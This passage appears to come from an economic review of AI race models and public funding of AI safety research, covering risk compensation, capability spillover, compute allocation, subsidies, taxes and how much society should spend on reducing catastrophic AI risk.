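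Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also lower the risk of doom when the number of firms is below a critical level, because firms then put enough of the extra resources into safety. Above that level, the extra resources raise the risk. In an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capability.

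The expected value to a firm of achieving AGI also changes from positive to negative at the critical number. Above it, firms still race because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. A firm that drops out gives up its chance of winning but still faces most of the risk. Giving these firms more resources only helps them run a race they would all prefer to avoid.

### Faster safety progress and the decision to slow down

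Firms in these models choose once, but real developers can watch each other and adjust, so they could slow capability development together. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed this in September 2026 to give safety research time to catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when profit-seeking firms would slow down together without a government forcing them.

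Two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. Outside research raises a safety threshold at a constant speed, g, less than 1. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits forever. Otherwise there is no risk. A firm's profit grows at rate a with its own capability and shrinks at rate b with its rival's, where a is larger than b.

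In the simplest case, the disaster strikes at a constant rate, h, whenever the leading firm is above the threshold. The two strategies that matter are then racing at full speed forever and "pacing". If the firms start level with each other at the threshold, pacing means advancing only as fast as safety does.

- If h is below (1 − g)(a − b), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If h lies between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, both are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
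- If h is above (1 − g)a, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

Suppose a = 2, b = 1 and h = 0.3. If safety advances at half the top speed of development, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the firms race. If it advances at 0.9 of the top speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. Firms that pace can now develop quickly without danger, so they have less to gain from breaking away. A subsidy that speeds up safety research could therefore end a race.

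But a different kind of safety research could start a race. If g stays at 0.9 but better containment makes it less dangerous to be above the threshold, cutting h from 0.3 to 0.05, pacing forever is no longer an equilibrium and the firms race. With a constant hazard, a race that never stops eventually leads to disaster. This is an extreme form of risk compensation, because fear of disaster had been holding the firms back.

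Faster safety progress doesn't always end the race. If the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily but slowly enough with distance above the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as development can. A leading firm also keeps racing when safety is already far behind, because it would have to give up too much growth while it waited for safety to catch up, and this favours early subsidies over late ones.

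Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide its progress before deploying a system, it can build a lead before its rival reacts, and the longer the delay, the more tempting this becomes. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator with access to unreleased models could shorten the delay. Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that teams take more risks when they know about each other's capabilities. Their teams choose safety once and cannot respond later, so they learn only how close the race is. Firms that can respond can also use the information to reward restraint. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) present a companion model where stopping is permanent and find that very poor monitoring allows equilibria in which neither firm ever stops.

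### How much of the safety gain a race gives back

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the problem with a model of three companies developing AI from the point where it can automate machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human experts in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research. Arriving early improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any company destroys the value of all three.

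A company accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the cumulative hazard, roughly the risk added up over time, by at least

N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

Here N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term contains N because each company counts only one Nth of the danger it creates. The second term is what a company could take from its rivals by finishing sooner. With Gan's values the terms are 0.75% and 7.5%, so a company wants a reduction of about 8.3% for each month it waits. A rule that binds every company and maximises their joint value would require a reduction of only 0.25% per month. The companies finish in 18 months with a 75% probability of catastrophe when they race, and in 69 months with a 6% probability under the rule.

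Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research. The results illustrate how the forces interact and are not forecasts. They are useful here because Gan also varied how much each month of safety research achieves.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if companies do not respond | Research share they choose | Risk after they respond | Part of the gain lost |
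|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% | – |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% | 29% |

The companies race faster, which cancels between a quarter and a third of the benefit, but the risk still falls. Safety research adds nothing to capability in this model, so the loss is entirely risk compensation. The companies also race faster when safety research is less productive. When its productivity is three-quarters of the baseline, they raise their research share to 95% and the risk reaches 89%, because waiting no longer adds enough safety to be worthwhile.

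Requiring more safety work has a similar result. When Gan raises every company's safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the companies increase capability research from 50% to 75%, taking the computing power from customer services. The risk falls from 75% to about 54%, but it would fall to about 4% if the companies also followed a common rule on capability research. Gan uses this comparison to assess the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that commits six companies to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed. He concludes that the audits could reduce risk without slowing the race.

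The companies in his model cannot reduce their own safety work when outsiders do more, because he fixes the safety share in each case. If outside work crowded out their own, as in Tsoy's model, the loss would be larger.

### Why the models disagree

The models largely agree that more competitors make the race more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find this when the same resources are split among more firms, and in Gan's main calculation the risk rises from 53% with two companies to 81% with four. As an exception, Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because the winner is then more likely to be a highly capable team with no need to cut corners.

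The models differ more on how much of a safety gain survives. In the safety-performance tradeoff model, competition can erase the whole gain, while Gan's companies lose at most a third of it. This is probably because Gan's companies start close to a performance boundary and have little room to respond. They already use half their computing power for capability research, and raising that to 95% would shorten the race only from 18 months to 14.6. Companies that were holding back much more could lose a larger share of the gain.

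Models also disagree about whether danger deters firms from racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a high enough hazard rules out permanent racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents the opposite result, with a larger potential catastrophe widening the range of conditions where firms deploy at an expected loss. Its model gives the winner a large prize and later firms little, so a firm that waits loses the prize and still faces the risk of catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep earning profits when they are level or behind, and each can slow down expecting the other to do the same.

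## The condition for lower net risk when safety research adds capability

In most of the race models, safety research does not itself make a system more capable, so capability spillover has to be added separately. The formula below adds it to the developers' response and compares the total with the direct safety gain. The formula is simple accounting, not a result from any published model, so it shows which quantities a funder would need to know but does not give their values.

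### Adding up the effects

Let C be the capability of the most advanced systems and S the stock of safety knowledge, meaning what developers know about making such systems safe. Hazard, H, is the risk of catastrophe added up over time, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). For small risks the two numbers are almost equal. Suppose that

ln H = constant + *a* · ln C − *b* · ln S

A 1% rise in capability raises hazard by about *a*% when safety knowledge is held constant, and a 1% rise in safety knowledge lowers hazard by about *b*% when capability is held constant. Suppose a subsidy raises safety knowledge by 1%.

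1. The direct safety gain lowers hazard by *b* percent.
2. The research also raises capability by σ percent through spillover, which adds *a*σ percent to hazard. (In the model of Jensen and colleagues, σ stood for something else, the probability that nobody causes a disaster.)
3. Developers respond to cheaper safety by raising capability another ρ percent, which adds *a*ρ percent.

Hazard therefore falls only if

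*b* > *a*(σ + ρ)

or, put differently, if σ + ρ is less than *b*/*a*. Whether capability makes safety harder or easier determines *a*. If it makes safety easier on balance, *a* is negative, and spillover and the developers' response both reduce the risk.

If *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the dividing line is at 0.5. For these values, the table shows what happens when a subsidy doubles safety knowledge, starting from a 10% probability of catastrophe.

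| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Spillover (σ) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Developers' response (ρ) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Change in hazard per 1% of safety knowledge | −0.4% | +0.4% |
| Probability of catastrophe, direct gain only | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| With spillover | 5.9% | 7.7% |
| With spillover and response | 7.7% | 13.0% |

In the first case, capability gains cancel 60% of the reduction in log hazard, so the subsidy still lowers net risk. In the second case, they cancel 140%, so the subsidy raises it. Spillover and the response are each below 0.5 in the second case, so neither would have reversed the benefit alone.

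Trammell's model of a single developer fits the same formula. Its hazard is C/S, so *a* and *b* are both 1. In his results, ρ is 1 when k is 0, above 1 when k is positive, and 0 once a limit on capability binds.

Adding σ and ρ treats them as independent, which they may not be. A developer that is holding back a more capable system for safety reasons gains little from spillover, because it already has capability it is unwilling to use. Its ρ may be large, however, so the main problem is risk compensation. A developer that is going as fast as its chips and staff allow has almost no room to respond, but it will use whatever extra capability comes out of safety research, so the main problem is spillover.

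### Which of the numbers anyone can measure

Spillover is the easiest to measure. Researchers can train the same model with and without a safety technique and compare its scores on capability tests. This measures the effect on one model, but not the effect of what other people later build on the technique. To measure ρ, researchers would need to know what developers would have released without the subsidy, and developers may take years to respond to it.

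Nobody can measure *a* or *b* directly, because no AI catastrophe has happened. Forecasters can guess their values, and researchers can count how often models misbehave in tests. But a technique that halves misbehaviour in tests may not halve the risk of catastrophe.

Another difficulty is that capability has no natural scale. Suppose that whenever a model's score on one benchmark doubles, its score on another quadruples. Then σ is twice as large on the second benchmark, and *a* is half as large. The product *a*σ is the same on either benchmark, provided both numbers come from the same one. So a funder can't multiply the spillover from a coding test by a forecaster's estimate of how risk grows with computing power.

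Crowding out shrinks the direct gain and the spillover in the same proportion. The subsidy therefore has a smaller effect on risk, but crowding out doesn't change whether it helps or harms unless the developer spends its savings on capability.

### Complements and substitutes

Two things are complements if having more of one increases the value of getting more of the other, and substitutes if it decreases that value. From a developer's point of view, much safety work is a complement to capability.

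Suppose a company could sell $100 million of work by AI agents if they never made a harmful mistake, and its sales fall in proportion to the share of jobs with such a mistake. If the agents finish 60% of jobs without one, the company sells $60 million. Safety research that raises the figure to 90% adds $30 million in sales. For a more capable agent with a potential market of $200 million, the same research adds $60 million. The research also increases the commercial value of capability, because moving to the more capable agent adds $60 million in sales before the research and $90 million after it.

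Because the research adds capability, the company will adopt it without any law or subsidy, and so will careless rivals that would never accept a safety measure that cost them money. But the research has also raised the reward for the more capable agent by half, so all of these companies will spend more to build it first, which speeds up the race.

A rule that an agent must ask a person before every risky action is closer to a substitute. The more the agent can do alone, the more work each interruption delays. Research on such a rule does little to speed the race, but developers probably won't adopt it unless somebody pays or compels them to. A funder who avoids complements to keep σ low may therefore have to pay for adoption as well as research.

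Capability can also complement safety *research*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe the argument that alignment progress depends on frontier progress. Results from weaker models may not carry over to the systems that researchers eventually need to align, so it helps to study more capable ones. More capable systems can also do some of the research themselves. If this argument is right, slowing capability would slow alignment research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present it as part of the case for racing, but they reject that case, partly because they expect a race to make safety research less effective.

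The calculation can include this dependence. If each 1% of capability adds half a percent to safety knowledge, *a* falls from 2 to 1.5 in the example, and the dividing line for σ + ρ rises from 0.5 to 0.67. This ignores any further spillover from the added knowledge. The second case, at 0.7, would then be only slightly harmful. The dependence would have to be much stronger for extra capability to reduce the risk by itself.

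### Why the harm of spillover is a matter of months

Without safety research, developers would usually still have found the same capabilities, only later. If capability researchers would have discovered a technique nine months after safety researchers did, publishing it brings later systems forward by at most nine months. The harm is that people have up to nine months less to learn how to make those systems safe. The world would have faced the rest of the danger from those systems anyway.

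A spillover therefore does little harm in a crowded field where someone else was about to publish the same idea. It does more harm if no one else was close to having the idea, or if safety research would have progressed rapidly during the lost months.

Joe Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety*, an essay on using AI systems to do safety work, describes this in terms of a capability frontier and a safety range. The capability frontier is the most capable system a developer has built, and the safety range extends up to the most capable system it could deploy safely. Danger arises when the frontier moves beyond the safety range. In the bookkeeping, 1% more safety knowledge lets capability rise by *b*/*a* percent with no change in hazard, so the safety range grows by that amount, while the frontier advances by σ + ρ percent. Net risk falls if the range grows by more than the frontier advances, which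 is the same condition as before.

Carlsmith expects two feedback loops to drive progress in capabilities and safety. In the first, AI systems speed up capability research, which produces better AI systems. In the second, safe AI systems can speed up safety work, which gives people safe access to more capable systems. Developers can keep the second loop ahead by making safety research faster, or by becoming better at judging risk and holding back when necessary.

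Carlsmith's essay also describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but not yet able to disempower humanity. A month in the sweet spot could improve safety much more than a month before it, because AI systems would be doing much of the safety research. A spillover that shortens the sweet spot would then be worse than one that brings its start forward by the same amount. But he is unsure whether a usable sweet spot will exist, and thinks developers might pass through it too quickly to benefit.

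### Gan's model of computing power

Gan (2026) models the timing in more detail in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. In the model, a regulator decides how one company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. At "full speed", the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. At that speed, the company takes 18 months to cover the same stretch of development as in Gan's race model, while its total computing power doubles every six months.

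The model has two kinds of danger:

- **Hazard per month** builds up for as long as a system of a given capability is in use, because each month brings new opportunities for misuse or for the system to act against its developers' intentions.
- **Hazard per step of capability** comes from training each stronger system, however long the company takes to do it.

Slower progress increases the first kind of risk, since the company spends longer at each level, and leaves the second unchanged. But it also gives safety researchers more time before the company reaches each level, and safety knowledge reduces both kinds by the same proportion.

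At the 5% share, a month of safety research lowers all later hazard by about 8%, which allows a rough estimate of how much spillover adds to risk. If a safety technique brought every later milestone forward by three months without changing the time between them, hazard would be about 29% higher. The technique would have to cut hazard by about 23% to offset this increase.

In the main calculations, customers can lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months. If the regulator uses this allowance to raise safety research to a constant 14.8% of computing power, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. Concentrating the safety work early lowers it to 51%. The best plan of this kind that Gan found starts with more than a third of computing power in safety research and returns to 5% by the halfway point in capability. Early work helps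 more because knowledge gained early protects against nearly all of the later danger, and because customers lose less when the company has fewer chips and weaker models. If the probability of catastrophe starts at 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

The baseline assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout, so this timing doesn't rule out a later sweet spot. Under Gan's assumptions, safety research would have to become more than about three times as productive over the period for its computing power to rise relative to customers'. Help from advanced AI could conceivably raise productivity that much.

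These figures, like those in the race model, are not forecasts. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the probability from 75% to 40%. If safety research is a quarter as productive and the underlying dangers are the same, the full-speed probability is 98%, and a constant safety share of 14.5% lowers it only to 97%.

The extra computing power can also come from capability research. Taking a point of computing power from capability research reduces hazard by 25% more than taking it from customers, because it also slows progress at the frontier, but it delays better products. Gan finds that, in the baseline, taking computing power from customers involves a smaller loss if they can use the freed chips as soon as the capability race is over. If they cannot, Gan finds that capability research should contribute too.

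The answer also changes when capability research takes more than about 64% of computing power. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so it may overstate the share spent on research, but it supports taking the computing power from capability research.

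### What changes when safety work also advances capability

Gan then considers a regulator that must choose fixed shares before it knows how safety research works. He tests 13 possibilities, which he calls technologies. In three of them, each unit of computing power used for safety also counts as a fifth of a unit of capability research.

The table shows the probability of catastrophe for five of the 13 when customers can use all the freed chips at the end. The fixed rule gives 50% of computing power to capability research, 14.5% to safety and 35.5% to customers. The last column shows the best constant shares a regulator could have chosen if it had known which technology it faced.

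| Safety technology | Full speed | Fixed rule | Best choice with knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Baseline with spillover | 75.0% | 58.7% | 53.2% |
| Safety progress grows with total computing power | 59.2% | 35.2% | 35.2% |
| The same with spillover | 59.2% | 36.2% | 30.3% |
| Weak safety research that transfers poorly to stronger models, with spillover | 98.6% | 98.1% | 97.8% |

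Under the fixed rule, spillover raises the probability of catastrophe by only 0.6 percentage points in the baseline, offsetting about 4% of the reduction from safety work. The effect is small because there is much less safety research than capability research. Raising safety research's share from 5% to 14.5% adds the equivalent of 1.9 points to the 51 points already in capability research. Returns to research also diminish, so progress speeds up by less than 2%, and the final milestone arrives about six days earlier.

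The larger change is in the last column. Spillover gives customers better models sooner, which makes up for some of the services they lose. A regulator that knew this could move more computing power into safety without exceeding the limit on lost services, lowering the probability to 53.2%. In this scenario, learning that safety work adds capability is a reason to do more of it.

Gan measures the effect of ignorance as the gap between the last two columns. At this limit on lost services, the gap never exceeds 0.15 percentage points in the ten technologies without spillover, but it reaches 5.9 points with spillover. Learning whether spillover exists would eliminate that worst-case gap, while learning whether safety research is weak would not reduce it. This favours paying for better measurements of spillover, though the calculation assumes the measurements are free and perfectly accurate.

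The small increase in risk is not very reassuring, for three reasons. The one-fifth figure is an assumption. The model also spreads spillover evenly over all safety computing power, whereas a single discovery such as RLHF could bring later systems forward by months. Most importantly, the regulator sets the shares in the model, so the company cannot respond to safer technology by pushing harder on capability. A company in a race might put the gain from spillover into capability, whereas the regulator would have put it into safety.

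Gan's race model includes a response from developers but omits spillover, while the model here does the reverse. The response cancelled between a quarter and a third of the safety gain in Gan's model, whereas spillover cancelled about 4% in this one. Adding these figures is crude, but both models suggest that safety research would still reduce net risk if it is as productive as he assumes, and that the developers' response matters more than ordinary spillover.

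Companies would also have to keep better records before a regulator could apply such a rule. Anthropic estimates that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety in one week of 2026, but the estimate relies on best-effort labels. According to Gan, the company plans its computing power as a single pool instead of by individual task. Even perfect records of which team used which chips would not show how much the safety work advanced capabilities.

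### When standing still is dangerous

In Gan's allocation model, slowing capability research reduces hazard only if safety research is at least 16% as productive as in the baseline. Below that level, the extra months produce too little safety knowledge to make up for the longer exposure to danger, so a spillover that speeds up capability research lowers the risk.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) make a more general argument for speed in *Existential Risk and Growth*. Suppose existing technology carries some risk of catastrophe every year. If technology stops advancing, that risk continues, and a catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain. Long-run survival therefore requires reaching a state where the yearly risk falls towards zero, and getting there faster means less time exposed to the risk. For example, at a risk of 1% a year, the probability of catastrophe is 39% over 50 years, but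 22% if the same stages take 25 years.

Faster growth can also lead to better precautions. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and their future is worth more, so they will sacrifice more for safety. Under the best policy, risk first rises with technology and then falls. In one illustration, the probability of long-term survival is about 65%, and jumping ten years ahead raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. In the revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high.

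The argument is weaker if the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them. If each new technology carries a single fixed risk, the speed of development doesn't affect the total risk unless policy changes. If developing several at once is more dangerous than developing them one after another, moving faster can increase the risk. The strongest results also require policymakers to balance consumption and safety well, at least eventually.

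A more important limit for safety subsidies is that the basic result applies to a *balanced* acceleration, which brings forward everything that affects the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the result fails. Hazard is the level of technology multiplied by an index that falls as protective tools and policies improve. The index follows a fixed schedule, 1/(1 + t)², where t is time. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, total hazard over all time is 2 and the probability of survival is about 14%. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5 while the index stays on the same schedule, total hazard is infinite and the probability of survival is zero.

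Capability spillover can be this kind of unbalanced acceleration, because it brings AI systems sooner, but not necessarily the laws, institutions and other research needed to control them. The case for faster growth is therefore a poor defence of spillover in general. But it does show that a funder must compare earlier capability with the dangers of waiting, including those from AI systems already in use, rather than count every month of acceleration as harm.

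### Changing the direction of technology

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of differential technological development in 2002, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones instead of changing the pace of all technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that this could work better than a general change of speed. They give the example of supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies that make it easier to engineer pathogens. Gan describes moving computing power between safety and capability research as a quantitative form of the same idea.

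AI safety research is harder to separate from the dangerous technology than vaccines are. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected to treating the safety range and the capability frontier as separate, since few interventions seem to move only one of them. Carlsmith agreed that they are not independent, but still found it natural to think of safety as having to keep up with capability.

A funder can still lower net risk with research that adds capability, provided the research extends the safety range by more than it advances the frontier. The size of the safety gain matters as well as the spillover. Suppose two projects cost the same, with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1 as before. The first raises safety knowledge by 10% and has a σ + ρ of 0.4, so it lowers hazard by about 2%. The second raises safety knowledge by only 2% but has a σ + ρ of 0.1, so it lowers hazard by about 1.6%. The first project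 is the better purchase, even though it adds twenty times as much capability.

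## The economic case for public money, and for subsidies over taxes

Research can lower net risk and still be a poor use of public money, because developers might have paid for it themselves. The usual case for public funding is that anyone can use a safety finding at no extra cost, the finder captures only part of its value, and most victims of a catastrophe would be outsiders. Some of these reasons hold better than others when the research also improves the developer's products.

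### Testing the argument on profitable safety research

Even when safety research also advances capabilities, rivals can use it for free unless its developer keeps it secret. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that AI safety research consists mostly of intangible things such as algorithms, which are expensive to develop and easy for others to use. OpenAI profited from RLHF, yet any rival could use the published method for free. A funder can prevent secrecy by making publication a condition of the grant.

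The claim that the finder captures too little is weaker, because a small share of the benefits doesn't prove that research needs a subsidy. If a safety project costs $10 million and would bring society $50 million in benefits, a developer whose share is $15 million will go ahead without help, even though it captures less than a third of the total. If its share is only $6 million, it will need a grant of just over $4 million to go ahead.

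However, many decisions are about how much research to do, and research can still be underfunded in those cases. A developer collecting human feedback will stop when another batch costs more than it adds to profits, even though that batch might still benefit other people. Public money is useful when it funds these additional batches, but it is wasted on batches the developer would have paid for anyway.

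Profit also steers research towards faults that customers notice. A company can charge more for a model that invents fewer facts, but few customers will pay more for a slightly lower chance of a disaster that would mostly hurt other people. The argument based on harm to outsiders therefore still applies to a company that spends heavily on profitable safety work.

It can also count against a subsidy, because if the research adds capability, some of the extra danger falls on outsiders too. In the example, suppose outsiders gain $35 million from the safety improvement and lose $45 million from the added capability. The developer still wants to do the project because it gains $15 million, but society as a whole gains only $5 million from research that costs $10 million. The usual economic reasoning would then favour a tax on the project.

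*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls public grants essential for exploratory safety research but suggests compulsory insurance as another option. If every developer had to join the same mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, the mutual could pay for research from premiums and share the results with all its members. No developer could leave the others to pay. But an insurer has little reason to prevent losses too large for it to cover, so grants would still be needed for research on the worst catastrophes.

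### How much to spend

These arguments suggest that safety spending is too low without showing by how much. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) estimated what a society should spend if it cared only about people alive today. US government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of GDP per person. If the danger arrives once in the next 10 to 20 years, this could justify spending 5–10% of income every year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

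The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, so the right budget depends on how much risk the money removes. For the best share of income to spend, s, Jones derives

s / (1 − s) = η · δ · v

where η is the percentage fall in risk from a 1% rise in spending, δ is the probability of catastrophe, and v is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption, or about 180. With η = 0.01 and δ = 1%, the right-hand side is 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

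In the full model, η changes as spending rises. The baseline assumes a 1% risk that arrives after ten years. It also assumes that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that half. The table shows the best budget when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Best yearly spending (% of GDP) | Remaining probability of catastrophe |
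|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| Society also values one future generation | 29.5 | 0.56% |

Better research does not always justify a larger budget, because a smaller budget is enough when spending is very effective. A large budget is also hard to justify when spending does little, because much of it is wasted.

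Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including initial risks between 0% and 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP a year in about 65% of the runs, but zero in 33%, mostly because those runs combined a low risk with ineffective research.

Under Jones's baseline assumptions, spending 1% of GDP every year for a decade would lower the probability of catastrophe only from 1% to about 0.97%. Even this reduction is worthwhile because the value of life is high. But he chose the effectiveness figures for illustration, and nobody has measured them. His result is also a total for society, so it does not show how much of the money should be public, which depends on what developers would spend by themselves.

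### What a capability spillover would do to Jones's answer

Safety spending cannot raise capability in Jones's model. Income follows a fixed path, which AI may make steeper, and safety spending only reduces consumption and risk.

If capability gains, including the developers' response, cancel 60% of every reduction in risk, the effect in the model is the same as lowering the removable share of the risk from 50% to 20%, and the best budget falls from 15.8% of GDP to 5.9%. In the baseline, the first dollar of spending yields about $4.20 in benefits. If capability gains cancel more than about three-quarters of the risk reduction, that dollar yields less than it costs, and the best budget is zero. If they add more risk than the safety work removes, safety spending makes a catastrophe more likely.

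Extra capability would also raise income, which is a benefit in Jones's model. If income rose enough, research that increased the risk of catastrophe could be worth funding under the model. A government might accept that trade-off, but it should judge the research as an investment in capability and not pay for it from a safety budget.

### Rewards and penalties in a race

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards for safe developers with penalties for unsafe ones. In its model, a developer that takes precautions bears a cost and advances at speed 1. One that skips them advances at a higher speed, s, but if it wins, it has a probability p of losing everything it gained in a disaster. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy has been more successful.

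With a large prize, developers as a group do better by skipping precautions if p is below 1 − 1/s. But copying spreads unsafe development whenever p is below 1 − 1/(3s). For s = 1.5, the two limits are 33% and 78%. When p is between these limits, most developers become unsafe, even though all of them would be better off if everyone were safe.

| Probability of disaster | Best for the developers | What they do without incentives | Effect of rewards | Effect of penalties |
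|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | None | Can suppress unsafe development |
| 33–78% | Safe | Unsafe | Can reduce unsafe development | Usually reduce it more |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | None | None |

Han and colleagues call the top-right result over-regulation because penalties stop developers from taking risks that are beneficial on average. Rewards never stop developers from taking such risks, so Han and colleagues consider rewards the safer choice when the size of the risk is unknown, and penalties the stronger tool when it is clearly high. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) likewise warns that unconditional penalties can lower social welfare in a short race.

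Safe developers apply these incentives themselves, unlike taxes and subsidies, which come from a government. They penalize an unsafe rival by, for example, reporting it or refusing to work with it, and they give rewards by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action slows their own progress. Safe developers that give no rewards do better than those that do, so rewarders remain rare. This is the public-good problem again, and it is a reason for a third party to pay for the rewards.

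The case against penalties also depends on who suffers in a disaster. In the model, only the developer that took the risk loses anything, which is why a 30% chance of disaster can count as acceptable. Suppose a safe group of developers earns 1, while an unsafe group earns 1.5 but has a 10% chance of a disaster that leaves it with nothing. The unsafe group earns 1.35 on average, more than the safe group. If outsiders also lose 5 in a disaster, the average net benefit of unsafe development falls to 0.85, and a penalty that stops it is no longer over-regulation.

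Rewards, which take the form of extra speed, look harmless partly because safe developers in this model pose no danger however fast they go. In the race models where capability itself adds danger, speeding up a careful developer can increase the risk. Rewards could then also do harm, by producing too much capability rather than too little.

### Subsidies, audits and fines in an ordinary market

Tsoy compares government policies more directly, using his model of a language-model provider and the companies that build products on it. A subsidy makes safety training cheaper, which raises both safety spending and profits, but the government has to fund it and choose the right recipient. If the product companies already do some safety work, subsidizing them makes the final product safer, while a modest subsidy to the provider only leads them to do less safety work themselves. If they do none, the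 provider should get the subsidy.

Audits and fines need no subsidy budget. An audit can require a minimum level of safety, and a larger fine makes accidents more expensive, so companies invest more to avoid them. Both reduce profits, and if the requirements are strict enough, companies may stop using the language model, or the provider may leave the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, which favours audits, since real auditors can miss faults.

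Slower adoption counts as a loss in this model because using a language model lowers a firm's costs. A travel agency with a good chatbot can sell trips more cheaply, which benefits its customers and raises its profits. Tsoy's main measure of welfare adds these two gains and leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, although he considers that harm in an appendix.

In a race towards much more powerful systems, faster adoption can also do harm. Sales help to pay for the next model, and wider use creates more opportunities for something to go wrong. If lower sales delayed that model, safety researchers would have more time. At the racing pace in Gan's model of three companies, one more month before the final milestone would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. A fine that slowed adoption would still deprive people of useful products, but the gain in safety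 would offset part of that loss, whereas a subsidy that sped up adoption would reduce safety.

### Taxes that could pay for safety research

Jones ends his paper by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that developers use to train and run AI models, and spend the revenue on safety research. The tax would make capability more expensive, which a safety grant does not do, but it would also make developers' own safety work more expensive. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a tax on computing power should have the opposite effect of a price cut. It would make developers safer if capability strongly undermines safety, and less safe if it does not. In the second case, the research funded by the tax would have to improve safety enough to offset the loss.

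A tax on the winner's profits would not change the price of safety work, but it could weaken the incentive to race. In Gan's model, companies compete for a commercial prize that makes up half of the industry's total value. When he reduces the prize to a quarter of the total, they cut capability research from 50% of their computing power to about 8%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. Gan does not model taxes, but a tax that took two-thirds of the prize would have the same effect on the companies' incentives. A subsidy that paid every company the same amount would also make winning matter less, while one that mainly raised the winner's profits would speed up the race.

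The best source of funds may also depend on the size of the programme. In his work on computing power, Gan finds that taking computing power from customers stops being the less harmful option once they lose more than about 30% of the services they would have received during the race. Beyond that, taking it from capability research does less harm, even if customers could use the freed chips afterwards. This favours taxing capability research directly over taxing every use of a chip.

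### Whether subsidies add to private spending

Additionality is the share of subsidised research that would not have happened, or not as soon, without the subsidy. *The impact of R&D policies* (Fornaro, 2026) reviews about 20 years of evidence on public support for research and development (R&D) in many industries. Most of the studies found that grants and tax credits led companies to spend more on R&D overall, rather than just replacing money the companies would have spent anyway.

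The average effect may be small, though. Fornaro describes an analysis of 52 studies by Dimos and colleagues (2016). After adjusting for publication bias toward positive results, they rejected the idea that public support reduces private R&D, but found only a weak increase. *Information asymmetry, risk aversion and R&D subsidies* notes that in earlier reviews, about 40–45% of estimates showed no additional R&D or a reduction in private spending.

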